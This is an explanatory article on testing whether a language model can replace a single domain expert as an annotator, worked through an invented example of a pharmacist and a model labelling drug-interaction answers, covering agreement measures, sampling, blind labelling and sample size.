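# Testing whether a language model can stand in for a single domain expert

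## What a comparison with one expert can be used to show

Annotation means assigning a label or a score to each item in a collection, such as marking emails as spam, rating translations for fluency, or sorting court decisions by topic. Whoever assigns the labels is an annotator, or labeller. Researchers use the labels to train and evaluate AI systems and, in fields such as medicine and political science, to turn documents into data they can count.

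Until a few years ago, the annotators were nearly always people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work because they are fast and cheap and do not tire. A model can take instructions and an item and return a label. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) lists uses that include labelling new datasets, grading other models' answers and extracting findings from academic papers.

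*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of annotation practice in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, shows how cheap a model can be. Twelve academics coded 72 annotation tasks from published papers by hand, at a cost of about €6,300 in staff time. A model then coded 2,667 tasks for €8,300. That is roughly €88 a task for the people and €3 for the model, but the human figure includes double coding and resolving disagreements, so the comparison somewhat favours the model.

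The same audit found a shift towards specialist annotators. Annotators with high expertise did 19.2 per cent of the tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 and 37.2 per cent in papers from 2022 to 2025. Crowdsourcing, or paying many workers through an online platform, fell from 46.7 to 25.0 per cent. The shift is large, but the exact shares are uncertain because expertise and recruitment were among the fields on which the human coders agreed less.

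Specialists are expensive and have other jobs. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by an oncologist at up to $500 an hour, and some tasks take several hours. Hiring a second specialist doubles the cost for labels that look like duplicates to whoever pays. Many projects therefore have a single expert label a sample while a model labels everything. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a similar arrangement, in which the main check on the model was one expert's labels for 320 responses.

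A model's record on other specialist tasks is a poor substitute for such a check. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' labels with those of experts in finance, law and biomedicine. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the experts on 86.5 per cent of items in one legal dataset and 47 per cent in another. Current models are far stronger, so these levels mean little now, but the gap shows that a model's agreement with experts can vary widely between tasks in the same profession.

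### One pharmacist and one model

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist reads 100 randomly drawn answers that an AI system gave to questions about drug interactions, and labels each one safe or unsafe. The pharmacist has no time to label the other 5,000 or so answers. The hospital gives a language model the same instructions and the same 100 answers. The pharmacist marks 20 answers unsafe, the model marks 18, and 12 answers are on both lists.

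| | Model: unsafe | Model: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist: unsafe | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Pharmacist: safe | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The hospital compares the model's label with the pharmacist's, which is called the reference label. A reference label may be wrong. Agreement is the share of items that two labellers give the same label. Here, the model and the pharmacist agree on 86 of 100 items (12 plus 74). In 8 of the 14 disagreements, the pharmacist would have stopped the answer and the model would have let it through.

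The model and the pharmacist agreed on 86 per cent of answers, but a program that marked every answer safe without reading any would agree with the pharmacist on 80 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and it calculates the chance level from how often each labeller uses each label. The pharmacist marked 20 per cent of answers unsafe and the model marked 18 per cent. If they had done so at random, they would be expected to both choose "unsafe" for 3.6 per cent of answers and both choose "safe" for 65.6 per cent, and so agree on 69.2 per cent. Their actual agreement was 16.8 percentage points higher, out of a possible 30.8. Kappa is the ratio of these two numbers, about 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Many studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also uses 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, and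 that works for more than two labellers.

### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Whether anyone can rely on a set of labels is really three questions, and the standard way of dividing them comes from the study of content analysis. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, separates them by the kind of failure each one picks up:

- Stability: the same person gives the same item the same label on a later occasion. The measure of it is self-agreement, also called intra-annotator agreement.
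- Reproducibility: another qualified person, working independently from the same instructions, gives the same label. (Krippendorff's word here is replicability.)
- Accuracy: the label matches a trusted standard or, put simply, it is true.

Krippendorff ranks evidence of accuracy above evidence of reproducibility, and reproducibility above stability. Researchers mostly settle for reproducibility because trusted standards for measuring accuracy are rare, and a standard that covered every item would make further labeling unnecessary.

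Judgments can be stable or reproducible without being accurate. A pharmacist who wrongly believes that two drugs are harmless together will mark the same answer safe in March and again in June. Two pharmacists who learned from the same outdated reference table will agree with each other and both be wrong. However, *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that low self-agreement reduces both reproducibility and accuracy, since a person who changes their mind at random cannot consistently match a colleague or the truth.

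*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is one of the few studies to check all three on the same task. Its annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order of the responses reversed, no rating moved by more than a point. Between annotators, though, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The size of the gap is uncertain because "within a point" is a more lenient standard than alpha. Still, these annotators were evidently consistent in judgments that the others did not share. The study also planted pairs of identical responses, for which the right rating was beyond dispute. The hospital could do something similar by slipping in an answer that recommends a notoriously dangerous combination. That would catch inattention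 but reveal little about the borderline answers, where an error is most likely.

A single expert can demonstrate only one of these three properties, stability, and only by labelling some items twice. The pharmacist labelled each answer once, so the table above is not evidence of any of the three.

The same division applies to the model. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) compares repeated runs of one prompt to one person labelling the same items twice, and reworded prompts to different people labelling them. A model that returns the same 100 labels on every run has shown stability, the weakest of the three.

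### Four claims that one agreement figure seems to support

On the strength of 86 out of 100, the hospital might be tempted to assert any of the following.

(a) The model reproduces this pharmacist's labels. Showing this requires one round of the pharmacist's labels on a random sample of answers, and the model's labels for the same answers.

(b) The model's labels are closer to this pharmacist's than an available non-expert's are. Showing this also requires labels for the same answers from people the hospital could recruit who lack the full qualification, such as pharmacy trainees.

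(c) To show that the model could replace a second pharmacist, at least one other qualified pharmacist must label the same answers, so that we can measure how closely experts agree with each other.

(d) The model's labels are correct. Showing this requires answers whose safety was established without relying on the pharmacist's opinion.

One round of one expert's labels bears directly only on (a).

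Even (a) is narrower than it looks, because it applies only to the particular expert consulted. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked the scores of an automated judge, and their individual agreement with it ranged from a kappa of 0.66 to one of 0.88. A team that could hire only one of them would have published a middling result or an excellent one, depending on which expert it chose. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports a similar split. Three models agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95 per cent of claims and with another on 80 to 90 per cent. The two annotators labelled different claims, so some of the difference may come from the claims themselves. But some of it seems to come from how strict each annotator was. One model flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, which the study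 attributes to the model applying a stricter rule to borderline cases.

Claim (b) depends on how well the alternative labellers do, so it can be true when the model's agreement with the expert is mediocre and false when it is high. Suppose a model matches the pharmacist on 86 answers of 100. If trainees match on 80, the model looks like the better choice for the remaining 5,000, but if they match on 92, it looks like the worse one. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of how people and models label evaluative language, recommends checking for every new task whether the model outperforms trained non-experts. Tseng and colleagues deliberately left non-experts out because crowd-workers might not produce satisfactory labels in specialised fields. That is reasonable for measuring models against experts, but it does not help a hospital that needs 5,000 answers labelled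 and cannot have the pharmacist do it.

For (c), the hospital needs to know how often a second pharmacist would agree with the first, and it doesn't have that figure. If the two would agree on 85 answers, the model's 86 is about what another expert would achieve, but if they would agree on 97, the model falls well short. Agreement varies too much between tasks for the hospital to assume a typical value. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports replications in which three doctoral students independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Their average pairwise agreement ranged from 53 per cent on one task to 99 per cent on another.

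That study is also the best recent evidence that claims like (c) can hold. In it, 13 models worked on the same texts with the same instructions. On the seven tasks where the students agreed better, their alpha with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' alpha with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The students, who also wrote the paper, worked without training or discussion, and they caution that the result does not show how models compare with trained expert coders. The study therefore gives a hospital some reason to expect that a current model might stand in for a second pharmacist, but the hospital would still need to test it.

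The most common mistake is to infer (d) from (a), and papers encourage it because they often report agreement with human labels as "accuracy". Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a human label differ, the comparison cannot show whether the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or the text and instructions allow both readings. For an example of the last case, suppose an AI answer states that two medicines can be taken together "with monitoring". The pharmacist marks it unsafe because patients at home have nobody to monitor them, while the model marks it safe because the advice is right as written. If the instructions never mentioned monitoring, neither has made a mistake. The table would also look the same whether the pharmacist was wrong on all 14 disagreements or on none.

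### Why the usual advice is to use several annotators

Textbooks advise having several people label the same items. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) states the underlying assumption that labels count as reliable when multiple annotators agree on them to a degree that suits the purpose of the study. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, explain that labels might reflect something in the items that other people could also see, or they might reflect one person's idiosyncrasies, and only other people's labels can settle which. They add that the labellers should be "common enough to be found elsewhere", so that somebody could repeat the exercise. A lone specialist almost by definition does not meet this condition, which is why the standard methods fit this situation badly.

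A panel's majority vote also cancels some individual errors. Suppose three pharmacists each label 90 per cent of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 72.9 per cent of answers, and exactly two are right on another 24.3 per cent, so the majority label is right about 97 per cent of the time. Any two of them would agree on only 82 per cent of answers, while a flawless labeller would agree with each of them on 90 per cent. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found this pattern in labels for hate speech on TikTok. An independent expert who relabelled 120 items had an average kappa of 0.65 with the individual crowd-workers, who averaged 0.47 among themselves. The study uses this result to justify taking the crowd's majority label. The benefit depends on independent mistakes, because a majority vote can't correct a mistaken belief that all three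 pharmacists share.

A model tends to score better against a panel's combined label than against any one member's, because the combined label contains less noise. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that the model's ratings agreed with the average of three human ratings more closely than the raters agreed with one another, and gives the reduction in noise from averaging as the likely cause. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the model matched the labels that the coders had settled by discussion 79.9 per cent of the time and the same coders' individual labels 74.8 per cent of the time, though Krippendorff's alpha hardly differed (0.61 and 0.60). The hospital should therefore not compare its 86 per cent with a figure that somebody else obtained using a panel.

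*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that disagreement among people is not always noise and can mark the items that the instructions do not settle. Nakamura and colleagues sorted texts by whether two of their three students agreed, then compared the models with the third. On the better-understood tasks, the models' average agreement with the third student was about 89 per cent where the other two agreed and 66 per cent where they split. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one troublesome task, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. When a pharmacist works alone, the answer about monitoring gets only one label, and nothing shows that a colleague would have labelled it differently.

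Finally, Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three human annotators for their alternative annotator test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model may replace people. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and the omitted person each match the remaining annotators. With three pharmacists, two remain each time, and where those two agree there is a consensus to match. With two pharmacists, only one remains, so the model's result depends on that person's habits. Calderon and colleagues allow this but consider it less reliable. With one pharmacist, the test cannot be run because nobody remains to compare against.

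They advise someone in that position to recruit more annotators. If no one of equal expertise is available, they suggest recruiting less qualified people and testing whether the model's labels or the recruits' labels are closer to the expert's. This plan is workable for the hospital, but it tests claim (b) and treats the pharmacist's labels as correct from the start.

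## Drawing the sample and collecting the expert's labels

The hospital wants to know how well the model will label the roughly 5,000 answers that nobody will check, but it can only measure the model's performance on answers the pharmacist has labelled. Agreement on those answers is a fair estimate only if they resemble the rest, the model's output hasn't influenced the pharmacist's labels, and nobody has used those labels to tune the model. Most of the steps in collecting labels help meet one of these conditions.

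### Defining the population

The population is every item the model will label. The hospital should write down which AI system produced the answers, which months they come from, and whether patients or staff asked the questions. If the hospital later replaces that AI system, the new system's answers form a different population, and agreement measured on the old answers may not carry over.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which used one model to judge the responses of others, faced such a change partway through. Its authors had already collected responses for checking the judge when a new release, Sonnet 5.5, replaced Sonnet 5 among the models under study. They labelled 21 more responses, all from Sonnet 5.5 and covering every prompt condition, and compared the judge's labels with their own. A check of that size can detect a large drop in agreement but not a modest one. Even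 if a judge matches all 21 labels, its true agreement could plausibly be as low as 85 per cent.

In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, a guide drawn from their course for engineers, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend reviewing at least 100 fresh outputs whenever a team switches models or rewrites its prompts. The hospital should also repeat its check if it changes the labelling model, since the 86 per cent figure applies only to the model version and prompt it tested.

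### Drawing the answers

The simplest sound method is to number every answer in the population and have a computer pick 100 at random. Each answer then has the same chance of selection, so the sample differs from the population only by chance, and statistics can estimate how large that difference is likely to be. A convenience sample, such as a folder of answers somebody happened to save, offers no such guarantee. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes such samples as common when researchers check a model against experts.

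Husain and Shankar list several quicker ways to find faulty outputs, such as looking at the longest ones or those that users complained about. These methods are good for discovering what goes wrong but bad for estimating agreement, because the resulting figure describes only the unusual answers.

Random sampling is inefficient when one label is rare. If the pharmacist would mark only 5 per cent of answers unsafe, 100 random answers would contain about five unsafe ones, too few to measure how well the model catches them. The hospital can then stratify, which means dividing the answers into groups and sampling more heavily from the group where unsafe answers are more common. It has to form the groups from something it can know about every answer before the pharmacist labels any, such as the model's label.

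Suppose the model has marked 900 of 5,000 answers unsafe and the other 4,100 safe. The hospital draws one in ten of the answers marked unsafe and one in fifty of those marked safe. Each drawn answer's weight is the number of answers it stands for.

| | Model: unsafe | Model: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the population | 900 | 4,100 |
| Answers drawn | 90 | 82 |
| Weight of each | 10 | 50 |
| Pharmacist marks unsafe | 60 | 8 |

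The pharmacist has labelled 172 answers and found 68 unsafe ones, about twice as many as a random draw of that size would yield. The model caught 60 of the 68, or 88 per cent, but this unweighted figure overstates how well it does in the population. With the weights, it caught 600 of an estimated 1,000 unsafe answers, or 60 per cent, as in the original example. The unweighted sample also understates agreement, at 78 per cent instead of 86 per cent.

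Even the weighted estimate is less certain than one would expect from 68 unsafe answers, because it depends on the eight the model missed. If the pharmacist had found four misses instead of eight, the estimate would have been 75 per cent. Drawing heavily from the answers the model flags therefore helps the hospital study false alarms more than misses. To study misses, the hospital would do better to group the answers by something other than the model's label, such as whether they mention a medicine on its high-risk list.

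### Setting development answers aside

The hospital needs two separate sets of labelled answers. It uses the development set to work out the instructions, supply examples and compare prompts, and the test set to measure agreement after that work is finished. The 100 answers in the running example are all test answers, so the hospital might draw 140 and set 40 aside at random for development. It should make this split before anyone reads the answers.

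Near-duplicates need to stay in the same part of the split between development and evaluation. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used 20 per cent of its material for development and 80 per cent for evaluation, and assigned whole articles and conversations so that no source text appeared in both. The researchers extracted the human labels for the evaluation part only after sealing their plan. If a dozen answers concern warfarin with aspirin, the hospital should likewise keep them all in one part, or the prompt may contain a worked example almost identical to a test item.

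Without this separation, a developer might read the 14 answers on which the model and the pharmacist disagreed and edit the prompt to fix them, adding one sentence about monitoring and another about grapefruit juice. Agreement on the same 100 answers might then rise to 95 per cent. Part of that gain would come from rules that also help with other answers, and part from patches that fit only these. The developer could not tell from the 100 answers how much came from each. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even informal adjustments of this kind as cheating and compares them to p-hacking, where a researcher tries different analyses until one looks significant.

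Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, rated 540 generated texts for faithfulness to the source data and used those ratings to tune a prompt for one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. They then tested the final prompt on 108 texts that they had held out. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which penalises large differences on a rating scale more than small ones, was 0.555 on the tuning texts and 0.350 on the held-out texts. With the same prompt, the kappas of four other judge set-ups changed by no more than 0.05, so DeepSeek's drop was probably not just because the held-out texts were harder. The exact size of the drop is uncertain with only 108 texts, but even a drop half as large would matter to the hospital.

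Choosing the best of many prompts or models also inflates agreement, even if nobody edits them in response to errors. Suppose eight prompts would each agree with the pharmacist on 86 per cent of answers in the long run, and each errs on different answers. The highest-scoring of the eight will average about 91 per cent agreement on a sample of 100, and about 96 per cent on a sample of 20. Real prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same answers, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

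A small sample can also lead the hospital to pick the wrong prompt. Arawjo ran eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages on 120 messages, then simulated a developer who sees only 20 of those messages and picks the prompt that scores highest on them. That developer chose an inferior prompt 43 per cent of the time.

The hospital should therefore make all its choices using the development answers and run only the chosen model and prompt on the test answers. If the developer revises the prompt after a disappointing result, those 100 test answers become development answers, and the hospital needs to draw a new sample for the next test.

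Experts have so little time that the two sets can be tiny. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had 30 labelled samples, used 20 to optimise its judge and kept 10 for evaluation. The judge's average closeness to the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Separating the samples was right, but the improvement might be luck, because with only ten samples, one changing from complete disagreement to complete agreement would raise the average by 0.1.

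### Writing the instructions with the expert

Only the pharmacist can say whether "safe with monitoring" counts as safe for a patient at home. A model can make written instructions clearer without bringing them closer to what the expert means. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a model clarified existing guidelines without access to any human labels. Models that followed the clarified guidelines agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

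Hamel Husain's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes "critique shadowing", a method for getting an expert's knowledge into a prompt. One principal expert marks each output as a pass or a fail and writes a critique explaining the decision in enough detail for a new employee to follow. The developer puts these critiques into the prompt as worked examples. The model then labels outputs and writes critiques, the expert corrects them, and the developer revises the prompt until the model and expert agree often enough. Husain used this method at the software company Honeycomb to judge database queries that an AI system had written from plain-English requests. After three rounds, the model and the company's expert, Phillip Carter, agreed on more than 90 per cent of queries.

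Critiques suit a project with one expert because they add information to each label. A model can learn more from "unsafe, because the answer assumes that somebody will check the patient's potassium" than from "unsafe" alone, since the explanation includes a rule it can apply to other cases. Husain and Shankar prefer a single decision-maker, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", although any mistaken beliefs this person holds will also go into the prompt.

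The mix of examples in the judge's prompt also matters. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of AI-generated answers fixed and varied only the share of "yes" examples in the prompt. When the examples leaned towards acceptance, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one dataset and 15.6 on another. Examples that leaned towards rejection did not have this effect, but the study tried only one such set per dataset. If the hospital picked its examples at random, about four in five would be safe answers, so the prompt would lean towards acceptance. The hospital should instead choose roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples from the development answers, even though the test answers must keep their natural proportions or be weighted.

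### When the expert's criteria change

People often discover what they are looking for only after they start labelling. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners grade a model's attempts to pick out named entities, such as people and companies, in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing ones. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Several changed earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, just to stay consistent with previous grades.

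These practitioners were working on a task the researchers had supplied, so a pharmacist with long-settled habits might drift less. But Carter, an expert on his own company's product, also said that reading the model's explanations made him realise he had been inconsistent about certain edge cases.

When one person labels alone, their criteria can change without anyone noticing, because there is no second labeler to disagree and discuss the change with them. Suppose the pharmacist at first accepts answers that say "with monitoring", but after 40 test answers decides that patients at home cannot be monitored and starts to reject such answers. If three of the first 40 answers said "with monitoring", a model that follows the pharmacist's final rule will lose three points of agreement.

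The best protection is to let the criteria settle on the development answers. One of the nine practitioners thought that the software should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria. The pharmacist should note every change of rule and the answer that prompted it, and, once the changes stop, relabel the early answers without looking at the old labels. (A blind repeat round to measure self-agreement is a separate exercise, for which the criteria have to stay the same throughout.)

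If a new rule emerges only during the test, the pharmacist should go back and apply it to all 100 answers. Adding the rule to the model's prompt is harder to justify, because it tailors the prompt to the test. The hospital can leave the prompt unchanged and accept a lower figure, or add the rule and draw new test answers.

### Labelling the test answers blind

The pharmacist should label the test answers without seeing the model's labels or explanations. If the hospital has stratified the sample by the model's label, it should also shuffle the answers so that their order doesn't reveal those labels. Kochelka and colleagues, who labelled their own samples, hid the judge's initial scores and the names of the models that wrote the texts.

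People often adopt the suggestions they are shown. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd-workers sort quotations from community conversations by theme, some with a model's suggestions and some without. Workers who saw suggestions accepted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. The model then scored significantly better against labels made with its help than against labels made without it. The suggestions did not save time, but they made most groups of workers more confident in their answers. A pharmacist's knowledge makes bad suggestions easier to resist, but on a borderline answer a pharmacist may be just as easy to sway as a crowd-worker.

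Critique shadowing breaks this rule on purpose. Carter worked from a spreadsheet that contained the model's verdicts and critiques, so some of the 90 per cent may reflect his judgments shifting towards the model's. That does no harm when the aim is to build a good prompt, and working this way helped him clarify his own criteria, but the 90 per cent cannot serve as a test result. The hospital can get the benefits of both methods if the pharmacist exchanges critiques with the model on the development answers and labels the test answers blind.

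Another shortcut is to ask experts whether they accept the model's labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two dangerous goods specialists rated how far they agreed with a judge's scores, and they broadly accepted 74 and 71 per cent of them. Reviewing labels is quicker than labelling afresh, but it probably overstates agreement, since a specialist who would have given an answer three points may not object to four.

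*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* accepts that labelling first prevents this kind of anchoring, but objects that it leaves the expert without support. Judging long answers against complicated criteria is tiring, and people overlook things. The article proposes that experts instead list the facts that matter for each question, and that a model then search the answers for them. This could work well for drug interactions, where the pharmacist could list the warnings an answer must contain. However, the hospital would then be testing a different procedure, and it would still need blind labels to check whether that procedure gives the pharmacist's verdict. In the meantime, a yes-or-no question and short answers reduce the burden on the pharmacist.

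The expert and the model also need the same information. If the pharmacist checks each answer against a reference database and the model sees only the answer, some of their disagreements will result from that difference in access. The hospital should either give the model the relevant entries or ask the pharmacist to work without them, whichever matches how the model will operate on the remaining 5,000. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, followed this principle when it validated its judge. Blind reviewers graded solutions with the same scoring guide as the model. The people who set the tasks also graded solutions, but the researchers excluded those grades from the agreement calculation because the task-setters knew the intended solution.

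### How many labels to collect

The number of labels needed depends on how precise the result has to be. If the model agrees with the expert on a share *p* of *n* random items, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*, so halving its width takes four times as many labels. If the model agrees with the expert on 86 of 100 items, the interval extends about 7 percentage points each way. To narrow that to 5 points each way, the hospital would need about 185 labels.

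The table below assumes that the hospital's results stay the same as the sample grows: agreement is 86 per cent, the pharmacist labels 20 per cent of answers unsafe, and the model catches 60 per cent of those. The table uses Wilson intervals, a variant of the formula that works better for small samples.

| Answers labelled | 95% interval for agreement | Width in points | Unsafe answers | 95% interval for share caught | Width in points |
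|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74–93% | 19 | 10 | 31–83% | 52 |
| 100 | 78–91% | 14 | 20 | 39–78% | 39 |
| 200 | 81–90% | 10 | 40 | 45–74% | 29 |
| 400 | 82–89% | 7 | 80 | 49–70% | 21 |

A hundred answers are enough for a usable estimate of overall agreement, but not for a good estimate of the share of unsafe answers that the model catches, which is presumably what the hospital cares about most. Only 20 of the 100 answers are unsafe, so the model might be catching four in five of them or fewer than two in five.

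It is therefore better to plan around the rarer label. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in an experiment, with an absolute minimum of 15, and the hospital might borrow that figure and aim for 30 unsafe answers. If 20 per cent of answers are unsafe, it will need 150 random answers on average, or about 195 to be 95 per cent sure of reaching 30. If only 5 per cent are unsafe, those numbers rise to 600 and about 790, and stratifying may be worthwhile. Even 30 unsafe answers would give only a rough estimate. If the model caught 18 of them, the interval around that 60 per cent would run from 42 to 75 per cent.

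Kim asks a related question: how many expert reviews does a study need if a model has also rated everything? The aim in this case is to estimate the experts' average rating across the whole population, such as the share of the 5,000 answers that the pharmacist would call unsafe. The model's ratings carry some information about that share, so fewer expert reviews can achieve the same precision. Solving Kim's variance formula for the number of expert reviews gives

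*n* = *N*(1 − ρ²) / (*N*/*n*\* − ρ²),

where *N* is the number of items that the model rates, *n*\* is the number of expert reviews that the study would need without a model, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the model's ratings and the expert's. In Kim's example, a study needs the precision of 200 expert reviews and ρ² is 0.7. If the model rates 2,000 items, 65 expert reviews are enough. If the study can afford 100 reviews, the model need rate only 400 items. However many items the model rates, the number of reviews never falls below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 in this example.

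The hospital would save less. The correlation in its table of 100 answers gives a ρ² of about 0.30, so it would need about 142 pharmacist labels to match the precision of 200. Kim argues that a model can be useful in this way even when its agreement with experts is modest. Arawjo, who rearranges the same formula to calculate the gain, recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using the method below about 0.2. The hospital's model falls between these values.

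Kim also shows that when a model predicts the expert well on one type of item and badly on another, the expert should review more of the type the model predicts badly. With a ρ² of 0.8 on one type and 0.1 on the other, this reduces the total number of reviews by up to 12.9 per cent. With 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction is barely 2 per cent, which would hardly be worth the added complexity.

All these savings depend on knowing ρ² before the study begins. Kim warns that a small pilot can overestimate ρ², which would leave the study with too few labels, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value. If the hospital's true ρ² were 0.15, it would need 171 labels instead of 142. The calculation also takes the expert's ratings as the standard and covers only one rater.

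The model's labels on unreviewed answers can make an estimate of how many answers are unsafe more precise, but they don't save any of the pharmacist's labelling for the agreement test. To estimate the rate of agreement between the model and the pharmacist to within 5 percentage points, the hospital still needs the pharmacist to label about 185 answers.

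## Measuring agreement, and the expert's agreement with himself or herself

The hospital's 86 per cent agreement has a 95 per cent interval of about 78 to 91 per cent, and its kappa is about 0.55. Neither number measures how many dangerous answers the model would miss. To find that out, the hospital has to look at the safe and unsafe answers separately.

### Results for each label

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that a labeller marks correctly, and specificity is the same share for truly negative items. If we count "unsafe" as positive and treat the pharmacist's labels as correct, the model's sensitivity is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent, with an interval of 39 to 78 per cent. Its specificity is 74 out of 80, or 92.5 per cent, with an interval of 85 to 97 per cent.

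Overall agreement is the average of the agreement rates for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 92.5 = 86. Because four in five answers are safe, this figure mostly reflects how often the model agrees with the expert on safe answers. The table below compares the hospital's model with three invented alternatives.

| | Unsafe answers missed (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
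|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's model | 8 | 6 | 86% | 60% | 92.5% | 0.55 |
| Cautious model | 2 | 12 | 86% | 90% | 85% | 0.63 |
| Lenient model | 14 | 0 | 86% | 30% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Always "safe" | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The first three models have identical agreement, but the lenient one misses seven times as many unsafe answers as the cautious one. A hospital worried about patients taking dangerous combinations would choose the cautious model and accept its false alarms.

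In the same counts, the pharmacist agreed with 12 of the model's 18 "unsafe" labels, a precision of 67 per cent. If a pharmacist later reviews everything the model flags, about a third of those answers will be fine. Unsafe answers that the model missed make up 8 per cent of all answers, so among 5,000 answers it would pass about 400 that the pharmacist would have stopped, with an interval of about 200 to 750.

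Precision depends heavily on how rare the positive label is. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider a labeller who matches the reference label on 90 per cent of positive items and 90 per cent of negative ones. The labeller's precision is 90 per cent when half the items are positive, 50 per cent when 10 per cent are, and 8 per cent when 1 per cent are. The F1 score, which averages precision and sensitivity, also drops. Sensitivity stays at 90 per cent throughout, so a figure measured on one collection of answers applies more readily to another.

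Kappa has the same weakness. If only 5 per cent of the answers were unsafe and the hospital's model kept its sensitivity and specificity, agreement would rise to 91 per cent but kappa would fall to 0.35. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave 100 items a yes-or-no label. All three agreed on 84 per cent of the items, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was only 0.25, and its interval included zero.

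That study also reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.88. AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to rare labels. The hospital's model would also score higher on AC1, at 0.80 instead of 0.55. But the program that marks every answer safe would score 0.76, so a high AC1 is not evidence that a model can find unsafe answers. Publishing the four counts is safest, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

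### Ordered scales, sets of labels and free text

Suppose the pharmacist graded each answer from 0 (harmless) to 3 (life-threatening). Plain kappa would penalize a 2 against a 3 as much as a 0 against a 3. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On this scale, a one-grade difference counts as a third of a full disagreement with linear weights and a ninth with quadratic weights. *Diagnostic accuracy of limited gastric biopsy strategies for detecting premalignant gastric lesions* uses plain kappa for whether a condition was present and linearly weighted kappa for its grade from 0 to 3, both on the same set of biopsies.

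That study calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random many times and measuring how much the result varies. It resampled whole patients, because biopsies from the same stomach are not independent. The hospital could similarly resample answers about the same pair of drugs as a group.

Weighted and plain kappas are not interchangeable. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* describes a test in which 15 readers graded 100 prostate biopsies. Their median quadratically weighted kappa against a consensus diagnosis was 0.82, and a deep-learning system's was 0.85. Since quadratic weights penalize one-grade differences only lightly, these values do not show that the readers usually matched the consensus grade exactly.

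For scores that can be treated as numbers, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the variation between items with the variation among scores for the same item. The ICC can be high even when exact matches are uncommon. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored medical students' summaries of clinical cases five times each. Every model had an ICC of at least 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa, which counts only exact matches, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. If the hospital acts on a cut-off, such as withdrawing every answer graded 2 or above, it should also measure agreement on which side of the cut-off each answer falls.

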